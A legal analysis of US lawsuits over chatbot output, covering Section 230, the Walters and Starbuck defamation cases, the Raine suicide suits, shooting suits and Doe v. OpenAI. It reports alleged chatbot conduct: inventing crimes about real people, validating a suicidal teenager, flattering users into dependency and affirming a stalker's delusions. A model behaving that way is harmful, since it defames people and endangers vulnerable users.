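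That definition, however, covers only the first condition, which is whether a company counts as running an interactive computer service. A company can meet that condition and still be the author of a particular sentence. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during the Supreme Court's hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023. He suggested that an AI program that generates poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and so would not be protected. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

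The argument from training data also rests on a confusion between words and information. A newspaper reporter learned every word in an article from other people too, but those people did not provide the article's accusations. In a defamation case, the relevant information is the claim that this treasurer stole this money. Unless that claim appears in the training data, the model builder cannot point to another person who made it. The America Online case differs because the wrong stock prices already existed when the vendor supplied them.

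Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, agrees. He told the Washington Post in March 2023 that the law would not be a defence when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal. Two months later, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for his company's technology. Neither statement settles the question, because courts interpret the words Congress enacted, not a sponsor's comments 27 years later, and Altman was discussing policy rather than giving up a defence on OpenAI's behalf. OpenAI has since invoked Section 230 in the suicide cases.

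The purpose of Section 230 is a better guide than either man's opinion. Congress worried that services would stop filtering if filtering made them liable for other people's posts. A company that is already liable for its model's own text has no such reason to stop, because each harmful reply it blocks is one it can't be sued over.

The America Online case may be more useful to a deployer than to a model builder. A shop that licenses a model to answer customers' questions is buying information from another company, as America Online did. The shop could argue that the model builder is the other "information content provider". If a court accepted this, the victim could sue only the model builder, which is usually richer than the deployer but has no direct dealings with the user. The argument gets weaker with everything the deployer adds, such as instructions to be provocative or a faulty document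 for the model to draw on. Neither Mark Walters's suit nor Robby Starbuck's tests this argument, because OpenAI and Google each offered the public their own chatbot.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated radio programmes and calls himself the loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights. He is also a spokesman for the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. ChatGPT wrote that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl was suspicious of the answer and established within 90 minutes that it was false.

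Walters sued OpenAI in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia. In January 2024 the judge refused to dismiss the case. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gave no reasons beyond the arguments, the file and "applicable law". OpenAI tried again that November with a *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), and won on 19 May 2025. That ruling rests on evidence, unlike the early rulings in *Garcia* and *Starbuck*.

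According to Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, which quotes the order at length, Walters lost on three separate grounds.

The first was meaning, since a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings about it. He also knew that the lawsuit was more recent than his version of ChatGPT's training data. The judge held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as "actual facts" without checking. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) also treats the disclaimers and Riehl's own disbelief as central to the ruling.

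OpenAI also won on fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued instead that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes invent things. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, because no amount of care could then protect a company that ran a language model. Negligence would not have been enough anyway, because Walters was a public figure. The Supreme Court requires public figures to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors, and Walters did not contradict him.

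There were also no damages. Walters admitted under questioning that the output had done him no actual harm. Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a retraction before seeking punitive damages, and Walters had not done so.

The facts in Walters were so weak that the case is little guide to stronger claims. Goldman calls the suit "terrible" and thinks Walters should have dropped it as soon as he admitted that he had lost nothing. He also notes that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat a defamation claim, no suit over a chatbot's mistakes will succeed. The order can be read more narrowly, because it combined the disclaimers with one reader's unusual knowledge of the foundation, the lawsuit and ChatGPT. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant has none of that knowledge and may never check the answer, and the tenant may never learn why the application failed.

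The ruling on negligence has wider implications. OpenAI's best evidence was its spending on accuracy, which gives other companies a reason to spend on it too. But Goldman points out that if industry practice defines reasonable care, the largest company helps set the standard by which a court will judge it. Smaller companies may struggle to meet it.

### Starbuck v. Google

Starbuck is a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and later dropped that case. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), decided on 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court accepted the facts in his complaint as true for Google's motion to dismiss.

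On those facts, Starbuck discovered in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would generate arguments for his execution when asked. He complained publicly on X, naming Google and several of its executives. A Google employee contacted him that day to help, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had failed and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, the same month. Starbuck sent written notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

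The claim concerns 22 statements that Google's AI tools made after those notices, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault and of raping a minor, and assertions that Starbuck had a criminal record and had pleaded guilty to shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Starbuck uses Bard's 2023 statements only as background, to show what Google knew, although Claims Journal described the ruling as one about Bard's output.

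Google argued that Starbuck had not properly alleged publication, actual malice or damages. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments. Delaware's standard for a complaint is lower than the federal one applied in *Garcia*, because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, while the federal standard requires that it be plausible.

That difference explains how the court treated the chatbot's statements about itself. To show that other people had seen the false statements, Starbuck relied partly on chatbot output stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe a machine that, by his own account, constantly lied about him. Judge Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not rule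 it out before anyone had examined the evidence, because it was at least possible that the system could inspect its own programming and had reported accurately on it. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, identifies the novel feature of the case as chatbot output that allegedly reveals wrongdoing by the chatbot's maker.

An allegation that rests on the chatbot's statements about itself is unlikely to survive the next stage. A language model generates those statements the same way it generates statements about Starbuck, and it normally has no access to other users' conversations or to its maker's motives. Google's logs will show how many people received each statement. Starbuck also has better evidence of publication. He says that his children and colleagues received the statements, and that two people approached him in 2025 about output they had received from Google's AI.

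Starbuck's most important allegation is that he sent notices to Google's legal department about what its products were writing about him, that Google did nothing, and that the statements continued. If he can prove this, Google can no longer defend itself by saying it did not know. Walters, by contrast, had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known what ChatGPT would tell Riehl. A public figure must still show that the particular people responsible for the publication had that knowledge, and Judge Adams acknowledged that there is almost no case law on who those people are when software writes the words. She would not assume that Google's lawyers were the wrong recipients. She had not seen the notices, so it is still unknown whether they identified any of the 22 statements.

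She also left open the effect of disclaimers. Google relied on *Walters*, but the complaint did not include Google's warnings, and she could not tell which users had seen them or what they said. She added that Google had cited no case on whether a disclaimer excuses a company accused of defaming someone on purpose. Unlike the approach in *Walters*, Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement, which helps plaintiffs. Google assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI system's output can be defamatory, so that question also remains undecided.

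Google did not raise Section 230 and the opinion does not mention it, but nothing in the ruling stops Google from raising it later. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), courts have held that a protected service does not become liable for a user's post merely because someone has complained about it. If the 22 statements were information from another provider, Starbuck's notices would not make Google liable for them.

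These cases do not support press reports that courts have "rejected" Section 230 for chatbots. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on meaning, fault and damages. Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* dealt with the First Amendment and product law. According to its description, the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with the law professor Eugene Volokh about Starbuck's suit, explains why Section 230 "offers no protection for AI-generated content". That is probably correct for an invented accusation, but it is a prediction about how judges will read the statute. Appeals courts established in *Roommates.com* and *Accusearch* that a company has no protection for content whose unlawfulness it helped to produce. They developed that rule for websites that handled other people's information, and neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* applied it to a language model.

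### Suing over the design instead

Plaintiffs who sue social media companies cannot say that the company wrote the harmful posts, so they have learned to contest the second condition of Section 230 instead, by bringing claims that do not treat the company as a publisher.

*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the model for this strategy. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed over a photo or video. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour, and one of them had opened the filter shortly before. Two of the families alleged that users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100, and that Snap knew or should have known it. Taking those allegations as true, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the suit because the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product. Snap could have met its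 duty by removing the filter or the incentive, without monitoring or changing anything its users posted.

Courts have since used a similar test for other features. As the Ninth Circuit described it in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Section 230 bars a claim if the alleged duty would require the company to monitor third-party content. The trial judge in that litigation, which covers thousands of suits over Facebook, Instagram and other platforms, went through the complaints feature by feature. She let many claims proceed but found that Section 230 placed "a fairly significant limitation" on them, because many of the features were ways of publishing what users had posted. She was also sceptical of the claims that the companies should have warned users, and allowed them only "for now".

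The strategy has had at least one large success. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming the mental health of K.G.M., whose suit Judge Kuhl had allowed to go to trial. Meta then asked the judge to overturn the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The objection is serious because an endless feed would hold few people's attention without content, so a jury cannot easily separate the harm done by the feed from the harm done by its content.

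Section 230 still defeats suits that depend on third-party posts. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case in which Rohingya plaintiffs from Myanmar alleged that content on Facebook had incited violence against them and their villages. Section 230 barred the suit because the content came from third parties, as Mealey's reported in *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Class Suit Against Meta Over Facebook Content* (2026).

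A chatbot company would have difficulty making Meta's argument about K.G.M., because the messages that held a user's attention were not posts by other people. If a court decides that a chatbot's output is the company's own information, Section 230 does not apply and the plaintiff can sue over the words themselves. Otherwise, a design claim about missing age checks can still go forward under *Lemmon*. That claim also fits Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and its ideas, so there is good reason to plead it however the court rules on Section 230.

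Design claims are much less useful to someone like Walters, whose only injury came from a false statement. When he blamed OpenAI's decision to release an error-prone model, the judge treated the argument as an attempt to avoid proving fault. Public figures would face a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court does not let them get around the actual malice rule by suing over published words under a different legal claim.

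Section 230 also protects defendants less than it did, even where it applies. Meta appealed before trial, arguing that the law protects a company from being sued, not just from paying damages. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit", so a company that loses the argument early can raise it again on appeal after a final judgment. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016. EFF explains that an immunity from liability, unlike an immunity from suit, does not require an immediate appeal. The Ninth Circuit did not consider whether Meta's defence was valid. According to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026), the ruling removed an obstacle to the first federal trial, brought by four states, with jury selection due to begin two days later.

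Many AI companies are based in California, within the Ninth Circuit. If a federal judge there refuses to dismiss a chatbot case under Section 230, the company will usually have to hand over internal records and go through a trial before it can appeal that ruling, unless the judge permits an early appeal. So a company may prefer to settle even if it expects to win in the end.

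## Raine v. OpenAI and the Florida State shooting suits: the user's own part in the harm

Because OpenAI deploys its own models in ChatGPT, it has no separate deployer to blame when someone sues over a death, so it blames the user. It argues in the suicide cases that a teenager was partly or wholly responsible for his own death, and in the shooting and stalking cases that a company is not liable for a crime its customer chose to commit. The second argument is usually stronger, but it weakens as the company learns more about the customer.

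### The Raines' claims and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. Their claims are strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *OpenAI*.

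Adam's parents allege in their complaint that ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist". When he worried that his parents would blame themselves, it allegedly replied that he did not owe anyone his survival. The parents also allege that OpenAI had the technology to detect dangerous conversations, stop them and send them to a human reviewer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the parents, OpenAI already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

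OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also invoked Section 230 and its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited them from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards.

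The Section 230 defence looks weak here because Adam's parents are suing over the replies ChatGPT composed, not over his messages, which were information from someone other than OpenAI.

The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best fact, but they could also count against it. They suggest that the model often did what a safety team would want. They also suggest that the software detected a danger more than 100 times and the conversation continued, which is what the parents complain about.

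### Whether the death would have happened anyway

Under the basic "but-for" test of causation, a defendant's wrong caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. California courts ask whether the wrong was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) and *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992) for that rule in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, and expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI to depend on it. The two tests usually give the same answer, because a wrong that made no difference is not a substantial factor.

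To decide causation, a jury has to compare what happened with what would have happened if OpenAI had behaved properly, so the answer depends on which failure the parents prove. If ChatGPT should have ended the conversations, the jury must guess whether Adam would have turned to a person, another chatbot or no one. If OpenAI should have alerted his parents, the jury must guess what they would have done. Causation is easier to believe if the failure was not alerting them, since most parents who learn that their son is planning suicide will act. But the court would have to accept a duty to alert parents, which is more demanding than a duty to end a conversation.

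The standard of proof makes causation all-or-nothing. *Bromme* concerned a delayed cancer diagnosis, and the court required proof that the patient would probably have survived with proper care. Suppose experts could show that a particular safeguard would save four in ten teenagers in Adam's position. His parents would lose, because the safeguard probably would not have saved him. If it would save six in ten, they would win on this point, and the court would not reduce their damages to reflect the remaining doubt. Nobody has reliable figures like these for chatbots, so the experts will have to argue from Adam's history and messages.

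Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts help OpenAI on this question, but only to a degree. A company that carelessly harms an unusually vulnerable person generally cannot escape liability by showing that a less vulnerable person would have been unharmed. If Adam disclosed those thoughts to ChatGPT, the disclosure is also evidence of the information OpenAI's systems had received.

The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, presents the opposite problem. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental health issues and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that he would have died anyway. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well)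 and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Such philosophical talk gives a company little warning, but a warning allegedly came in late March, when Mathias asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). What OpenAI should have done in the following weeks may matter more to the case than what ChatGPT wrote about Stoic philosophy.

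### Suicide as an intervening act

Even if ChatGPT made a difference, OpenAI can argue that Adam's own decision broke the chain of causation. Courts long treated suicide this way. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a careless defendant was not liable if the person who died understood what he was doing and could have controlled it, but could be liable if its carelessness had produced an uncontrollable impulse. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress was liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

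That distinction gives plaintiffs a reason to describe ChatGPT's effect on its users as a loss of control. The petition to coordinate the California suits, filed with the San Francisco Superior Court, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through constant availability, human-like mannerisms, flattery that mirrored the user's emotions and a memory that stored intimate details. Whether such dependency amounts to an uncontrollable impulse is a question for psychiatrists, and the standard in *Tate* is hard to meet.

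Some plaintiffs go further and accuse OpenAI of deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide, which is a crime in California. Four of the eight suits in the petition rely on negligence per se, meaning the breach of a safety law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Proving that OpenAI acted deliberately will be difficult, because the plaintiffs will probably need evidence that people at the company knew what the model was telling suicidal users and chose to let it continue.

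A better answer to the intervening-act defence comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which someone else's act does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act was what made the defendant careless. A hospital that leaves a suicidal patient unwatched, for example, cannot claim that the patient's suicide was unexpected. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI if it had a duty to design ChatGPT with suicidal users in mind, so the argument moves from causation to whether OpenAI had that duty.

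OpenAI's best precedent on duty is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A 24-year-old man died by suicide after pastors at his church counselled him, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on counsellors who were not therapists. It reasoned that foreseeing a suicide does not by itself create a duty to prevent it, and worried that liability would discourage people from offering counsel. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot has even less control over a user than a pastor has over a parishioner.

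The Raines can reply that the pastors' alleged fault was failing to help, whereas ChatGPT allegedly made things worse. Courts are much more willing to hold a defendant liable for creating a danger than for failing to rescue someone from it. Judge Conway found a duty in *Garcia* on that basis, though she was applying Florida law and assuming the alleged facts were true. *Nally* is therefore a serious obstacle to a claim that OpenAI should have called Adam's parents, but a weaker one to a claim that it should not have released a model that would validate a suicidal teenager.

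### Foreseeable misuse and shared fault

OpenAI's terms of use support two defences, misuse and contract. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if the maker proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it. Manufacturers must expect, for example, that people will stand on chairs and drive too fast. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is good evidence that the company foresaw such use. Its defence is stronger if a user took elaborate steps to disguise his purpose, because a jury might then decide that no reasonable safeguard would have caught him.

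Harm also becomes more foreseeable over time. After the Raines sued in August 2025, OpenAI could hardly say it had never imagined a teenager discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. Mathias Habib died eight months after that suit was filed.

The contract defence is that users agree to rely on ChatGPT at their own risk. But California lets minors cancel most contracts and does not let manufacturers disclaim strict liability for injuries to consumers. The clause may be a stronger defence against an adult who sues for negligence.

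Foreseeable misuse can still reduce an award. California adopted comparative fault, which reduces a plaintiff's damages by their share of the blame, in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975) and extended it to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978). In a wrongful death case, the fault of the person who died reduces the family's damages. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and put 30% of the blame on their son, the family would receive at most $7 million. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy but leaves this defence in place.

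Assigning a percentage of fault to a suicidal 16-year-old is difficult because juries judge a child against other children of similar age, intelligence and experience, and it is unclear what a reasonable child in a suicidal crisis would do. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Cowan v. Doering* (1988) that a hospital with a duty to stop a patient from harming herself could not reduce her damages by blaming her for doing so. This is more principled than dividing fault, which would let the hospital pay less because the patient did what it had a duty to prevent. The rule would apply to OpenAI only if a court found that it had a similar duty.

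Adults who survive can testify about what they believed and why, and OpenAI can question them about warnings they ignored. Two such plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, sued in October 2026, saying that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis from which they are now recovering. In *California cases to watch in 2026*, a lawyer named Yaghoubtil said he was particularly interested in how juries would divide responsibility between companies and users, because "this type of litigation has not been tested".

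### Thirty-three suits before one judge

The first answers will probably come from a court in San Francisco. In November 2025, seven sets of plaintiffs asked the California courts to manage eight suits, including the Raines', together. Five of the eight are wrongful death cases, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son.

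On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). Four more suits had been filed by then, bringing the total to twelve. Murphy found the cases complex, recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all of them until a coordination judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file motions over evidence or continue with challenges to the complaints. The Judicial Council, which runs the state's courts, then approved an initial batch of ten, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). The proceeding is called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431.

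It has grown quickly. Bernard and Hendrix counted four more private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join it. By 1 December 2026 it contained 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. No trial date or ruling on a demurrer had yet been reported.

Judge Schulman can decide legal questions once for all the coordinated cases, such as whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI calls it in its filings, a "software-based service". But the cases are not a class action, so each family still has to prove that ChatGPT caused its own loss. If he agrees with OpenAI that ChatGPT is not a product, the strict liability claims will fail, but the negligence claims can continue. The users' own conduct would still matter about as much as before, because comparative fault applies to both kinds of claim.

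### Victims who never used ChatGPT

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The people suing OpenAI over the shooting had not agreed to any terms of use and had done nothing that could count as misuse. Their legal difficulty is that the harm came through another person's crime.

In September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the Florida State shooting. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The motion was still pending in October. That month, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, Law360 reported.

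OpenAI presents the case as a failure to warn, and American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person's crime. The exceptions mostly involve a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, such as a jailer's with a prisoner. The widow bases her case on what OpenAI did. If ChatGPT helped plan an attack, the company's own product added to the danger, and she does not need to show that OpenAI had a duty to rescue anyone.

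Her description suits a design claim better. OpenAI's ignorance of one man's plans is a good defense against the allegation that it should have called the police about him, but a weak one against the allegation that it released a model that would help anyone plan a shooting, because a maker can foresee a kind of misuse without knowing who will commit it. Conway accepted a similar argument in *Garcia*, also under Florida law.

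Causation may be her greater difficulty. A man intent on a shooting can find most practical information through a search engine or a map. To show that ChatGPT made a difference, she will need evidence that it tailored advice to his plan or that the conversations strengthened his resolve. The second theory is closer to the suicide cases and depends more on what the chatbot wrote, so it also faces the First Amendment defence. *Rice v. Paladin*, the case about a manual for hired killers, helps her less than it might because the publisher had conceded that it meant to assist criminals.

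If she wins, how much OpenAI pays could depend on the state where the case is tried. Suppose a jury awards $10 million, of which $4 million is for economic losses, and finds the gunman 90% responsible and OpenAI 10%. In California, a negligent defendant owes all of the economic damages but only its own share of the non-economic damages, even if the other party at fault is a criminal. *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991) applied that rule to an attack outside a bar, for which the jury put 75% of the blame on the attacker and 20% on the bar. Under the same rule, OpenAI would owe the whole $4 million and a tenth of the remaining $6 million, or $4.6 million in total. Florida's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Merrill Crossings Associates v. McDonald* (1997), after a gunman shot a man in a shop's car park. It held that those responsible for the car park could not reduce their share by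 blaming a gunman they should have guarded against. Florida's legislature made an exception for property owners in 2023, but OpenAI is not being sued as one. If the older rule covers a chatbot company, OpenAI would owe the full $10 million.

### From the therapist's office to the chat log

The leading case on the duty to warn third parties also began at a university. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

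In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. Justice William Clark dissented, arguing that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that more violence might follow. California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

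People tell a chatbot company things they tell nobody else, as they do the psychologist, but the company has no training in assessing patients, no professional standard to follow and no agreed relationship of care. The court based the duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and in *Nally* the same court was later reluctant to extend similar duties to untrained counsellors. Plaintiffs will argue that OpenAI created the relationship by building something that behaves like a therapist. That argument is plausible for Adam Raine, whose parents describe such a relationship, but harder to apply to someone who used ChatGPT as a planning tool.

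Scale is another difference. According to the petition in the California cases, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If one user in a million were planning serious violence, that would be 700 people. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would produce 630 correct alarms and about 700,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be right. Under a duty to call the police about every alarm, officers would go to the homes of novelists, worried relatives and people with intrusive thoughts, and Clark's objection about confidences would be much stronger.

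This is a good argument against treating a stored message or an automated flag as knowledge. It is much weaker once an employee has read the conversation, because the employee can tell the novelist from the stalker. The pending suits differ on whether an employee had done so.

| Suit | Who at OpenAI allegedly knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Florida State | Nobody, according to OpenAI | Designed the model to refuse |
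| Tumbler Ridge | Its safety team | Told the police |
| Doe | A reviewer, and whoever answered the victim's notice | Closed the account; warned the victim |

The Tumbler Ridge suits concern a school shooting in British Columbia on 10 February 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), families filed seven of the suits in federal court in San Francisco that April, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but had not reported it. Later suits allege that officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, overruled the safety team's recommendation to alert the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputes this.

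If the families prove that allegation, OpenAI cannot rely on the difficulty of sorting real threats from false alarms, because its own specialists had done the sorting. It could still cite *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), in which the county had released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighbourhood, and he did. The California Supreme Court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened anyone in particular. A threat against a school may be equally general. But the *Thompson* court doubted that warning a whole neighbourhood would do much good, whereas the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have told the police about one person.

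### Doe v. OpenAI and the decision to restore an account

Jane Doe's suit contains the clearest allegations of knowledge. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed for her in San Francisco on 9 April, concerns a former boyfriend who, encouraged by ChatGPT, came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. ChatGPT allegedly rated him "a level 10 in sanity". After Doe ended the relationship, he used it to produce dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her. One scored his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues.

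According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated his account. An employee reviewed the account the next day and called the deactivation a mistake. The account allegedly contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting, including Doe. OpenAI restored it without restrictions and told none of the people named. On 13 November Doe sent the company a notice of abuse identifying him as her stalker. OpenAI replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and promised "appropriate action", but allegedly did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026 on four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. He was about to be released when Doe sued.

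These facts satisfy most of what *Tarasoff* requires, except that OpenAI is not a therapist. Doe was identifiable, a person had reviewed the account, and she had warned OpenAI of the danger herself. OpenAI's reply may also matter, because a company that promises to protect someone can become liable for doing it carelessly if she relies on the promise or if the carelessness increases her risk.

Her first claim is for negligent entrustment, which avoids the dispute over special relationships. An owner who lends his car to a driver he knows is drunk, for example, is liable for his own decision to lend it, even though the driver causes the crash. Doe says that OpenAI did something similar when it gave a dangerous man his account back. The claim would place little burden on the company, since it could have left the account closed without breaking a confidence or contacting the police.

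Courts developed negligent entrustment for physical objects, however, and OpenAI will presumably repeat that ChatGPT is a service. It can also argue that a text generator is not dangerous in the way a car is in a drunk driver's hands. Whether that is right depends on how the person uses ChatGPT. The man could have insulted Doe without help, but he probably could not have written dozens of reports that looked like a psychologist's work.

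On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order requiring OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court was due to consider a longer injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not decide liability. It required little of OpenAI, which said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe's account of the November notice contradicts the company's claim about when it was first informed. A longer ban would raise a harder question, because it would cut off a man who is not a defendant from a general source of information.

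Kahn also ordered OpenAI to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. The lawyers had drafted the complaint without the logs, relying on the reports he had sent Doe, his descriptions of his conversations, and emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her. The logs should show what information was available to the employee who decided that deactivating the account had been a mistake.

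## Google and Character.AI: licensing a model and hiring its makers

Unlike the families suing OpenAI, Megan Garcia also wanted compensation from Google, a company that did not run the app she blamed. Her case against it depended on work Google engineers did before Character.AI existed and on the computing power Google later sold to the start-up.

### What Google supplied and what it bought

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed that Garcia's account of the two companies was true. After refusing to release LaMDA in 2021, Google encouraged Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas to stay and keep developing the technology. They allegedly began working on their start-up while Google still employed them, and left that November.

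Google's cloud business began supplying Character Technologies with chips in May 2023 in exchange for a convertible note. In a $2.7 billion deal announced on 2 August 2024, Google received a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's model, rehired both founders and gave up the note.

In a licence-and-hire deal, Google licensed Character Technologies' technology and hired the start-up's key staff without buying the company. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character Technologies could keep using its model and license it to others. A licensee is responsible for what it does with its own copy of a model, but it has no obvious responsibility for the licensor's app. The deal also came five months after Sewell Setzer died, so it cannot have contributed to his death.

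Garcia therefore had to argue that Google was a supplier, based on its technology from before November 2021 and its chips from May 2023 onwards. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, so Google supplied the chips for about nine of the ten months he used it. The 2024 deal mattered to her mainly because the two men she blamed now worked for a company that could pay damages.

Google has publicly responded that the two companies are "entirely separate", which accurately describes who owned what. But a supplier and its customer are usually separate companies too, and product law sometimes still holds the supplier liable.

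### Published research, contributed technology and rented chips

Under Florida's component-parts rule, the supplier of a part can be liable for harm done by the finished product in two situations. The first is when the part was defective and the defect caused the harm, as when a faulty tyre bursts on a new car. The second is when the part was sound, but the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. A company that only sells a sound, general-purpose part, such as a switch, is not liable, because it cannot inspect every machine that contains one.

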